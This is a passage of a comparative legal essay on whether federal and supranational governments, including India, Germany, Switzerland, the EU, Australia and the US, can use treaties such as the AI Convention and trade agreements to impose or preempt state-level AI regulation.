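In India and Nigeria, a law protecting privacy and equality could count as implementing the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Malaysia is not a party to the Covenant, but it has ratified the conventions on the rights of children and disabled people, which would support a narrower law. It might also rely on the UNESCO recommendation. None of the three can join the AI Convention yet.

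| | India | Malaysia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: private high-risk AI** | Mostly covered already; Article 253 could remove the doubt over hospitals | Nearly all covered by federal powers | Mostly covered; some local services would need the assemblies' approval |
| **B: telling people they are dealing with AI** | No treaty needed | No treaty needed | Probably no treaty needed |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | Article 253 could cover systems that affect privacy or equality | Treaty law possible for councils and state departments after consultation, but not for Islamic law | Treaty law possible with 19 assemblies; otherwise each state must legislate |
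| **D: licences for frontier developers** | No treaty needed | No treaty needed | Probably no treaty needed |

Clause C again shows the main difference. India's Parliament could require a state police force to assess its face recognition software even if every state government objected. Malaysia's police are already federal, but if a state's Islamic court used software to calculate inheritance shares, Parliament probably couldn't use a treaty to regulate that software, because the organisation and procedure of those courts are part of the state subject of Islamic law. A Nigerian law on the software that state ministries use would need the approval of 19 state assemblies.

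### Speed and consent

India's rule is the fastest, but the states have no formal way to object. The national government also ratifies treaties without a vote in Parliament. In December 1996 the upper house debated a bill that would have required Parliament to approve treaties (Rajya Sabha, 1996). One member argued that the government could harm the country's economic sovereignty by acting without consulting farmers, industry and others. The bill did not become law. In 2010 a national commission on relations with the states recommended giving them a larger role in negotiating treaties that affect matters on which they legislate, but the constitution still doesn't require it.

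Malaysia's consultation rule takes little time and lets the states point out practical problems, such as councils without staff who can test software, but it doesn't give them a veto. When Parliament instead uses its power to make uniform laws on state subjects, a law has no effect in a state until the state's legislature adopts it, and the legislature can later amend or repeal it. The federal government therefore has an incentive to find a treaty to rely on, because it then only has to consult the states.

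Nigeria's rule protects the states best, and a law that 19 assemblies have approved may meet less resistance when officials enforce it. But the rule is harder to work with for AI than for children's rights, because the technology changes much faster. An amendment to a treaty law would also be a bill on a state subject, so it would probably need another round of approvals. The National Assembly could reduce this problem by putting only the basic duties in the statute and letting a regulator update the technical tests, but the states would then be approving rules they hadn't seen.

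## Who carries out a treaty in Europe's federations and the EU?

In Germany, Austria, Belgium and Switzerland, ratifying a treaty doesn't normally move lawmaking power to the centre. The Länder, regions or cantons carry out the treaty in the areas they legislate on, as Canadian provinces do. The four systems differ mainly in what the national government may do if a Land, region or canton fails to act. All but Switzerland belong to the European Union, which divides power with its members much as a federation does, though it isn't a state. The EU first regulated AI, and that regulation then gave it the power to join the AI Convention.

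### Germany: church schools and the Lindau Agreement

In 1933 Germany made a concordat, a treaty with the Holy See, that guaranteed Catholic schools. In 1954 Lower Saxony passed a school act that made schools for all denominations the norm, and the federal government took the state to the Federal Constitutional Court. In March 1957 the Court held that the concordat still bound Germany, but that the Länder (states) owed the federal government no duty to follow the concordat's rules on schools. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, leaves schools to the Länder, so the federal parliament couldn't pass a school law in Lower Saxony's place.

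The judgment left a second dispute unresolved, over who may make such treaties. Article 32 of the Basic Law gives foreign relations to the federal government, but it also lets the Länder make treaties, with federal consent, on subjects they can legislate on. Bavaria and some other Länder concluded that only they could make treaties on those subjects, while the federal government claimed that it could too. In the Lindau Agreement of November 1957, each side kept its legal position, but the federal government promised to obtain the agreement of the Länder before binding Germany to a treaty on subjects on which only they can legislate.

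A German Land that has agreed to a treaty can hardly object to carrying it out, but it may be slow to do so. Germany ratified the UN disability convention in early 2009. That November, Hesse's highest administrative court rejected a pupil's claim to attend an ordinary school instead of a special one, partly because Hesse hadn't yet made the convention's article on education part of its own law.

### Austria and Belgium: the centre as substitute

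Article 16 of Austria's constitution obliges the Länder to take the measures that a treaty requires in their areas of responsibility. If a Land doesn't act in time, the power to take those measures, including by legislation, passes to the federal government. The federal law lapses once the Land has passed its own. Suppose a treaty required public bodies to assess their AI systems and Tyrol did nothing about the software in its youth welfare offices. The federal parliament could legislate for those offices, and Tyrol could later replace that law with one that met the same duty.

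The Länder have some influence before this happens. If they give a joint opinion on a treaty that they would have to carry out, the federal government may depart from that opinion only for compelling foreign policy reasons. They can also make their own treaties with neighbouring countries and regions. One Land constitution, in JUSLINE's *Art. 54 L.V*, lets the Land parliament require that a treaty it has approved be carried out by statute.

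Belgium's regions and communities go further and make treaties on every subject they govern, including education, culture and much of economic policy. A treaty that covers both federal and regional subjects needs the approval of every parliament concerned. In October 2016 Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for two weeks by refusing to let Belgium sign it.

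Article 169 of the Belgian constitution lets the federal authorities temporarily act in place of a region or community to meet Belgium's international obligations. Under the special law that governs this power, they must normally wait until an international or supranational court has found Belgium in breach because the region or community failed to comply. They must also have given it formal notice and involved it in the court case.

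This condition would be hard to meet under the AI Convention, which has no court. The most likely way to meet it would be a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, because the EU has joined the Convention. Austria's rule is therefore far more useful to a national government that wants to act before anyone has won a lawsuit.

### Switzerland: one foreign policy, 26 cantons

Switzerland is drafting a law to carry out the AI Convention, so it may be the first federation to show how the treaty works in fields that a federation's central government doesn't control. Article 54 of the Swiss constitution, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999), makes foreign relations "the responsibility of the Confederation", the national level of government. The Confederation must "respect the powers of the Cantons and protect their interests".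 Swiss lawyers generally accept that it may make treaties on any subject, including those the cantons control.

Article 55 requires the Confederation to consult the cantons on foreign policy that affects their powers or essential interests, and to let them take part in negotiations when their powers are at stake. But the cantons have no veto. The Confederation can depart from their views if it gives reasons, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) in *Participation of the cantons in foreign policy* (2026).

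Under Article 56 the cantons can also make treaties on matters within their powers, so long as these don't conflict with federal law or interests or with other cantons' laws. Basel could agree directly with a neighbouring German district on common rules for AI in their hospitals. If Basel wanted the same agreement with the French government, the Confederation would have to conduct the talks.

None of these articles gives the power to implement a treaty, and Swiss lawyers have long disagreed about who has it in cantonal fields. Those who favour the Confederation argue that responsibility for foreign relations must include the means to fulfil treaty obligations. Those who favour the cantons reply that Article 54 protects cantonal powers. They also rely on Article 3, which leaves to the cantons all powers the constitution hasn't given to the Confederation.

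*Aufgaben- und Kompetenzverteilung im schweizerischen Bundesstaat* (Waldmann and Spiess, 2015), an opinion for the cantonal governments, sets out the general test for federal powers. The constitution can grant a power by implication if it is very closely connected with one the Confederation already has. The Confederation can't acquire a power through custom or because the constitution has a gap, and the cantons can't transfer one to it by contract. Supporters of a federal implementing power would therefore have to show that making a treaty and carrying it out are inseparable, which is difficult because the cantons have often carried out treaties.

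For example, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on government procurement covered the cantons as well as the Confederation. The Confederation passed a statute for federal bodies, and the cantons made an agreement among themselves on their own purchasing. Intercantonal agreements can give Switzerland uniform rules in cantonal fields without changing the division of powers, a problem raised in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen interkantonaler Vereinbarungen* (1995). However, they take time because each canton has to join.

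The dispute also has less effect in court than it would in Canada. Article 190 of the constitution requires Swiss courts to apply federal statutes. Waldmann and Spiess explain that even a statute that exceeds federal powers therefore displaces cantonal law. If the Swiss parliament ordered cantonal police forces to assess their AI systems, a canton could call the statute unconstitutional, but no court could set it aside.

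The cantons would have to rely on politics instead. Eight cantons, or 50,000 voters, can force a national referendum on a federal statute. Eleven cantons did so in 2003 over a package of tax cuts, and voters rejected the package the next year. They can also force a referendum on a treaty that requires new federal statutes, but the voters decide whether to reject it.

### What the Swiss justice office says about the cantons

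The main official study of the subject is *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), by Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz). The office concluded that the duty to implement the AI Convention would fall on the Confederation, the cantons or both, depending on the field. After ratification, officials would have to determine who has power over each of the Convention's obligations.

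The office used data protection as an example. The Confederation can regulate private companies through its powers over private economic activity, consumer protection and civil law, and it can regulate federal agencies because it organises them. Cantonal law governs how cantonal and municipal bodies process data, except where particular federal statutes, such as those on road traffic and old-age insurance, contain data rules that also apply to cantonal bodies. Education is mainly a cantonal matter.

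This approach favours the cantons in the dispute over implementing power, because under it the Convention creates duties but the power to carry them out must come from elsewhere. But the study didn't examine cantonal law, so it doesn't show which cantons already meet the Convention's standards. Kanton Zug has begun this work with a report on AI in its administration and courts, which considers what rules the canton needs.

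People couldn't usually enforce the Convention against a canton that was slow to carry it out. The Bundesamt für Justiz thought the treaty was too general for courts to apply directly, though it didn't rule out exceptions. If the canton had to act but could choose how, a court would probably only call on the legislature to act.

The European Convention on Human Rights might be more effective. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The Swiss office thought that existing human rights treaties might, in some circumstances, already oblige countries to legislate on AI. Many of those duties would again fall on the cantons. humanrights.ch's *Die kantonalen Mechanismen zur Umsetzung der Menschenrechte müssen gestärkt werden* lists welfare, health,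 access to justice, policing and education among the cantonal fields that Switzerland's human rights treaties affect most.

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 to ratify the AI Convention. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the federal communications office OFCOM, says the draft act will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government wants most changes to be sector-specific, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. It also plans voluntary measures such as industry standards.

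The public consultation should begin in spring 2027. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gives an earlier target for the bill, the end of 2026. Parliament must consider the bill after the consultation, and voters may then demand a referendum, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

### The EU: regulation first, treaty second

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in the EU treaties. It passed the AI Act in 2024 under two of them. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national rules so that the internal market works, and Article 16 lets it regulate personal data. Neither power depends on an international agreement about AI.

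The AI Act then gave the EU a power over foreign relations, under a principle the Court of Justice established in 1971. The *ERTA* case concerned a European agreement on the working hours of lorry and bus crews, a subject the EU's predecessor had just regulated. The Court held that once common rules exist, member states can no longer make agreements affecting those rules with non-member countries. Otherwise a member state could promise a non-member country something that the common rules forbid. Article 3(2) of the treaty now states the principle, giving the EU exclusive competence over an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

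The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applied this test to the AI Convention. It found that the Convention and the AI Act covered largely the same people and subjects, with similar exemptions. Since the Convention could affect the AI Act's rules, it concluded that the EU alone should join the Convention and carry it out only through the AI Act and other EU law.

Article 3(2) doesn't require EU law to match the Convention completely. In 2014 the Court held that the EU alone could negotiate a Council of Europe convention on broadcasters' rights, because EU law already covered most of the subject. A member state could object that the Convention deals with remedies for any significant violation of human rights by AI, while the AI Act places most of its duties on a list of high-risk uses. But the Commission also counted the EU's laws on data protection, discrimination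 and online platforms, which fill some of the gaps.

The Australian Parliament can use a treaty to regulate a field it otherwise couldn't. The EU, by contrast, could join the Convention because it had already regulated AI, and joining gave it no new power to legislate. If the EU lacks power over some use of AI in schools, for instance, it can't gain that power by citing the Convention.

Articles 114 and 16 therefore set the real limits on the EU. In 2000 the Court struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did not help trade between member states. A government could similarly challenge EU rules covering software that a police force writes for its own use. The EU has a much stronger case for regulating software sold across borders, even when the buyer is a school or hospital.

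### What member states can still do

A member state can't now join the AI Convention unless the EU authorises it. The Commission argued that a single vote in the conference of the Convention's parties wouldn't reflect the EU's weight. If the EU fails to obtain 27 votes there, one for each member state, the Commission might propose authorising member states to join. Germany or Belgium could then become a party alongside the EU, but EU law would still determine what each could promise.

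Member states are already bound through the EU, because an agreement it concludes binds them as well as its institutions. If Bavaria broke a Convention rule that falls within the EU's powers, the Commission could take Germany to the Court of Justice, even though Germany itself hasn't signed the Convention. Germany couldn't use the Basic Law's division of powers as a defence.

Each EU country still chooses its supervisory authorities and remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act also lets countries set tighter limits on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. On most other matters the Act covers, countries can't add their own requirements.

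A later AI treaty could be handled differently, because the EU must assess its powers afresh for each new agreement, according to the Commission's draft decision. The AI Act already regulates the most capable general-purpose models, which gives the EU a strong claim to negotiate civilian rules about them. A treaty that also restricted military AI would probably need the member states as parties too, and could take years longer because each would have to ratify it. In Belgium, ratification might again involve the regional parliaments.

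### Who supervises the Länder?

The AI Act applies to Germany's Länder without a German statute, but Germany had to decide who would enforce it. An early draft of the implementing law made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor for companies and public bodies alike. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, warned that federal supervision of AI used by Land authorities might violate the Basic Law, which generally leaves administration to the Länder.

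The law that Germany adopted avoids this problem. It took effect on 29 July 2026, according to DZ-CP. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows how it divides the work:

- **The Bundesnetzagentur** supervises AI unless the law names someone else. It also hosts an independent chamber for sensitive uses such as law enforcement, migration and justice.
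- **Authorities chosen under Land law** supervise AI systems that the public bodies of the Länder supply or use, including systems used by Land police forces. They also supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- **Existing product safety authorities**, many of which belong to the Länder, supervise AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur must encourage all these bodies to interpret the AI Act the same way, but it can't give orders to the Land authorities. The agency also receives complaints from the public. If a woman in Munich complained about software used by the Bavarian police, the agency would forward her complaint to the authority Bavaria had chosen and tell her which authority that was.

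The Länder did not all want this responsibility. The Bundesrat, the federal chamber in which the Länder governments vote, complained about the cost of the bill. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the cost of federal bills, reported estimated costs of €33.1 million a year for the Länder and €15.9 million for the federal government. In its formal opinion, the Bundesrat (2026) asked the federal government to use an exception in the AI Act that would let it take over the supervision of AI in products. The federal government refused because it wanted to use the existing authorities' expertise and avoid duplication.

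A Bundesrat committee tried again in June. *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) records the committee's fear that many Land authorities would interpret the AI Act differently and compete for scarce specialists. The committee wanted the federal government to look for a lawful way to centralise supervision, either through Article 87(3) of the Basic Law, which allows new federal agencies, or through a treaty between the federal government and the Länder. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that the attempt to reopen the bill failed in July.

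The committee had a good practical argument, because sixteen authorities will need experts who are already hard to find. But constitutional limits on central power can remain even when many of the people they protect would prefer central administration. The Länder can still agree among themselves to share a supervisor.

### Clauses A and C in Germany and Switzerland

| | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
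| **A: private high-risk AI** | The AI Act sets most of the duties; German law mainly chooses the supervisors | The Confederation can regulate most companies; private schools and clinics are less certain |
| **C: state agencies' own AI** | The AI Act covers high-risk uses; the Länder supervise their own public bodies | Each canton legislates for its own bodies, except where a federal statute already regulates their work |
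| **Power added by the AI Convention** | None | Probably none, though courts can't strike down a federal statute that claims more |

Germany couldn't enact clause A as written. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, developers will have to assess and test their systems before selling them, but many private companies that buy those systems will have lighter duties. Germany might add a duty for employers under the exception for workers. It probably couldn't add one for a private college that uses software to select students, because the AI Act already regulates that use.

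Switzerland has more freedom because it isn't in the EU. The Bundesamt für Justiz doubted that voluntary measures alone would achieve the Convention's aims in the private sector, and thought that duties on companies would generally need a federal statute because they restrict economic freedom. The Confederation could include most of clause A in that statute under its existing powers. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must also follow the AI Act, so a federal statute with similar tests would cost them less than one with different tests.

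Clause C shows how much depends on the EU. The AI Act will require a Land welfare office to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it. If Germany had ratified the AI Convention without any EU law in place, the *Concordat* judgment would have left it to the sixteen Land parliaments to impose that duty.

Switzerland will still depend on its cantons to carry out part of the Convention. A federal act could regulate the software a cantonal office uses for old-age insurance, since the office is applying federal law, but the canton would have to regulate the software that places children in its schools. If Switzerland uses the Convention's federal clause, the Confederation will only have to recommend such rules to the cantons, and a parent in a canton that ignores the recommendation will have no new protection.

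## Can a treaty be used to cancel state AI laws?

Clauses A to D of the example bill create duties, and a treaty that protects people can support some of them. Clause E cancels state AI laws, including stricter ones, so a central government that wants to base it on a treaty needs one that restricts regulation. Some trade agreements do this, though human rights treaties don't. But the trade agreements' rules on software deal mainly with source code, and they restrict national laws as well as state ones.

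### Why minimum standards don't support clause E

Like the older human rights treaties, the AI Convention sets a minimum. Article 22 preserves "the possibility for a Party to grant a wider measure of protection", and Article 21 preserves rights people already have under a party's own laws.

Neither article protects a Colorado statute from Congress. The country is the party to the Convention, and Article 22 lets each country choose whether to grant wider protection. A central government could join the Convention and cancel stricter state laws without breaching it, as long as the remaining rules met the Convention's standard. But it couldn't plausibly claim that the Convention required it to cancel them.

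Article 13 supports the government's case slightly more. It calls on parties to enable, "as appropriate", controlled environments where developers can test AI under official supervision. If a state law banned such a test, a national law could suspend the state law for that test. This would be a narrow exception, whereas clause E cancels state AI laws generally.

### Removing a state law or replacing it

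If Australia joined the Convention and Parliament enacted clause E alone, the external affairs power would almost certainly not support the law. The law would have to carry out a treaty duty, and no article requires a country to remove protection. The government might argue that uniform rules make compliance easier, but clause E alone would leave no national rules to comply with.

A law that sets a full national standard is much stronger, because under section 109 of the constitution a valid national law overrides a state law to the extent that the two are inconsistent. The laws are inconsistent if Parliament meant its law to be the complete law on the subject, even if a company could obey both. Australian lawyers call this covering the field.

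*Viskauskas v Niland* (1983) shows that a treaty-based law can displace a state law with the same aim. Aboriginal people had complained under a New South Wales statute that a business refused to serve them because of their race. The High Court held that the national Racial Discrimination Act was meant to be the complete law on racial discrimination, so the state's provisions on the subject had no effect. Parliament amended the Act within weeks to let such state laws operate alongside it.

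Parliament could use the same method for AI by enacting clauses A and C as a complete standard under Article 16 of the Convention. Section 109 would then override state rules on assessing and testing the same systems. State laws on other subjects, such as fake nude images, would stay in force. The national standard would have to carry out the treaty properly, so Parliament couldn't replace strong state laws with a token duty and still rely on the Convention.

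State governments' own use of AI is harder to cover. If New South Wales told its police to test face recognition more strictly than the national law required, clause E would cancel the state's instruction to its own officers. The state could argue under the *Melbourne Corporation* rule that this impaired its ability to govern.

American law draws a similar distinction. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Supreme Court said that a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, not just forbid states from legislating. Congress could satisfy that rule by giving AI companies a right to operate free of specified state laws, much as it freed airlines from state control of fares in 1978. It could do this under the commerce power, without a treaty. But a state's rules for its own agencies don't regulate private parties, so the part of clause E that covers them would probably fail.

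### Source code in trade agreements

Digital trade rules come closer to what clause E needs, because they forbid certain kinds of regulation. The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) sets out Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in July 2020. Under that article, a party may not demand access to source code, or to an algorithm "expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software.

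Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific agreement is an older and narrower rule. It binds Australia, Canada, Malaysia and Mexico, among others, but not the United States, which withdrew in 2017. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* quotes the text that limits the rule to mass-market software. Covington's *TPP Holds Major Potential for Digital Services and Commerce* (2015) describes exceptions for negotiated contracts and for legally required changes to code.

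| | US-Mexico-Canada, Article 19.16 | Trans-Pacific, Article 14.17 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code |
| **Whose software** | Software owned by a person of another party | The same, but only mass-market software |
| **Access for regulators** | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure | No similar general exception in the article |
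| **Main exclusions** | Government procurement; information held by or for a government | The same, and software used for critical infrastructure |

Supporters see these rules as protection against forced disclosure of trade secrets. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation makes this argument in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026). Critics think the rules stop governments from checking what software does. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that AI transparency laws may breach the rules and cites state laws that require audits of hiring algorithms. Representative Pramila Jayapal (2025) objected that Article 19.16 undermines AI regulation and right-to-repair laws.

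### Would a state AI law breach them?

The critics' concern applies to few current state AI laws. The safety frameworks required by California and the explanations required by Colorado don't generally involve handing over code. An auditor can compare how often hiring software rejects men and women without reading its code.

A state would be at greater risk if it made every developer give a private auditor access to its code before selling a product. The exception in Article 19.16 covers regulators and courts, not private auditors, and a check on every product is hard to call "specific". Illinois's bill on yearly outside audits could raise this problem if auditors needed the code. The state could still argue, under the agreement's general exceptions, that the audits were necessary to protect health or privacy.

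The owner's nationality also limits Article 19.16's effect on state laws. The article can protect a Toronto company's software from a Colorado law, but not software owned by OpenAI, an American company. It has a broader effect in Canada, because most leading developers are American. Policy Options (2026) describes the article as a structural problem for Canadian AI governance.

The article also allows much of clause C because it excludes government procurement. A state police force can require access to source code in its contract for face recognition software. It could then let outside researchers examine the code, as the UN committee on racial discrimination recommended.

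Clause D may be more open to challenge under the trade rule than most state laws are. If a Canadian developer could obtain an American licence only by opening its code to federal inspectors, access to the code would be a condition of sale. The government would have to argue that each inspection was a "specific" examination. The trade rule is therefore a poor basis for clause E, which is meant to remove state laws while leaving national ones in force.

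Australia could use Article 14.17 to displace some state law. The article is binding and precise, so the external affairs power would support an Act that stopped states from demanding source code from Japanese or Canadian owners of mass-market software. Under section 109 of the Constitution, the Act would override any conflicting state law. But it would not implement any treaty duty towards American owners, and it would not affect state rules on testing, notices and complaints.

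### Who can enforce the agreement against a state?

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement doesn't automatically cancel US state laws. Under the implementing statute, in the *Customs Duties* title of the U.S. Code, a court may declare a state law invalid for conflicting with the agreement only in a case brought by the United States. Nobody else can base a claim or defence on the agreement. A Toronto company facing a fine in Colorado would have to persuade federal officials to sue, or ask Canada to open a dispute with the US government.

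The statute gives no reason for this rule, but its history suggests that Congress was responding to states' concerns. Congress put similar provisions in its statutes on the North American and World Trade Organization agreements in the 1990s, when state attorneys general feared that trade agreements would expose their laws to challenge. Leaving lawsuits to the federal government protects states from claims by private companies. It also lets federal officials decide whether a trade complaint justifies suing a state. Congress protected its own laws more fully, because any federal statute prevails over the agreement in American courts.

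The Justice Department's AI task force could therefore bring a case under Article 19.16. Such a case could set aside a state law, but it would help only Canadian and Mexican owners, and only against demands for code.

### The 2026 review

The agreement required its three members to review it in July 2026, and some people feared that the review would widen Article 19.16. In a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky warned that technology lobbyists wanted similar secrecy for model weights. They asked the administration to promise not to sign trade agreements that preempt state AI rules. They also wrote that the current article blocks access to code outside open investigations. This slightly overstates the restriction, because regulators can also obtain code for a specific inspection or examination.

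Protecting weights would matter more than protecting code, because a model's behaviour depends largely on its weights. The current article doesn't mention weights. A developer could argue that they express an algorithm, but they are numbers produced by training, not text that a programmer wrote.

The USMCA joint review left the digital trade rules unchanged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the United States declined on 1 July to renew the agreement in its current form. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with annual reviews unless all three countries agree to extend it. ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, had found no formal three-country proposal on model weights by mid-October, according to its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

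Canada and the United States still disagree about the wider agreement. Prime Minister Mark Carney described the talks on 18 November as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

Trade pressure can lead a government to repeal a law without any ruling that the law breached an agreement. Canada completed the repeal of its digital services tax in March 2026 after American objections, although no trade panel had ruled on the tax. But that tax was federal, and the federal government couldn't repeal Quebec's rules on automated decisions to settle a similar complaint.

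### State laws that interfere with foreign policy

American courts sometimes set aside state laws that interfere with foreign relations. Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations* traces the doctrine through three Supreme Court cases.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that in practice stopped people in communist countries from inheriting property. State judges applied it by assessing how foreign governments treated property rights. The Court struck it down for intruding on foreign affairs, although no treaty or federal statute conflicted with it and the Justice Department had said that this particular case wouldn't unduly interfere with foreign policy. The Court has never again struck down a state law on that basis alone.

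In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion to adjust them. The Court held that the federal statute preempted the state law because the state law reduced that discretion. It did not rule on the *Zschernig* doctrine.

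*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the most useful precedent for opponents of state AI laws, because it concerned a disclosure rule. California made insurers publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. Presidential agreements with European governments favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with this foreign policy, although the agreements didn't expressly preempt state law.

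The Court suggested in *Garamendi* that a state has the weakest case when it merely takes a position on foreign policy. If the state is regulating a traditional state subject, a court should look for an actual conflict. Colorado's rules on hiring and lending software clearly regulate traditional state subjects. A state ban on private use of Chinese AI models would be more vulnerable, especially if legislators defended it as a way to punish China.

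### Could an agreement or accord on AI displace state law?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence couldn't displace state law by itself, because *Garamendi* relied on agreements with foreign governments and the accord is with American companies. The 2025 executive order on state AI laws isn't an international agreement either.

An executive agreement with another country would give the federal government a stronger but still doubtful argument. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court said that cases like *Garamendi* rested on the long practice of presidents settling claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens. An agreement on AI safety would not settle such claims, so a president who used one to override state law without Congress would need the courts to extend the doctrine considerably.

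The state law would also have to conflict with the agreement. California and New York already require some of the disclosure that Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover, so their laws would help achieve its aims. A conflict would be more likely if countries agreed to share reports of dangerous model behaviour in confidence and a state required companies to publish the same reports.

A treaty approved by the Senate would be a much stronger basis for canceling state AI laws, because of *Missouri v. Holland*. If the treaty set a single maximum standard for frontier models, Congress could override stricter state rules on those models. But no such treaty exists, and Congress could already set that maximum under the commerce power.

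### The value of state action

In *Federalism and the New National Security*, law professors Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr argue that courts should be slow to use broad foreign affairs doctrines against states. They studied state measures aimed at China and Russia, such as restrictions on TikTok, drones and land purchases. State laws can fill gaps in federal protection and strengthen enforcement. They can also create what Deeks and Eichensehr call productive friction, by making federal officials explain their policies and consider drawbacks they had overlooked.

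This argument applies well to state AI laws because Congress has passed no general AI statute. New York's incident-reporting rule can give federal officials information they might otherwise lack, and experience with it could help Congress write a national rule.

The case for state action is weaker when the national government is bargaining with a rival. In *Crosby*, the president needed to be able to offer Burma relief from sanctions, but Massachusetts could have kept its own restrictions in place. A state ban on Chinese models could cause the same problem if the president wanted to offer China access to the American market in return for safety commitments. Strict state testing rules, however, would rarely interfere with an agreement in which both countries promised to restrain their developers.

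Deeks and Eichensehr accept that federal law should displace some state measures, but they want judges to use the narrowest available ground. They also urge Congress to say expressly which state laws it intends to displace and which to keep. A court could then set aside a state's ban on Chinese AI models because it conflicted with a particular federal statute, without casting doubt on the same state's rules for software used in hiring.
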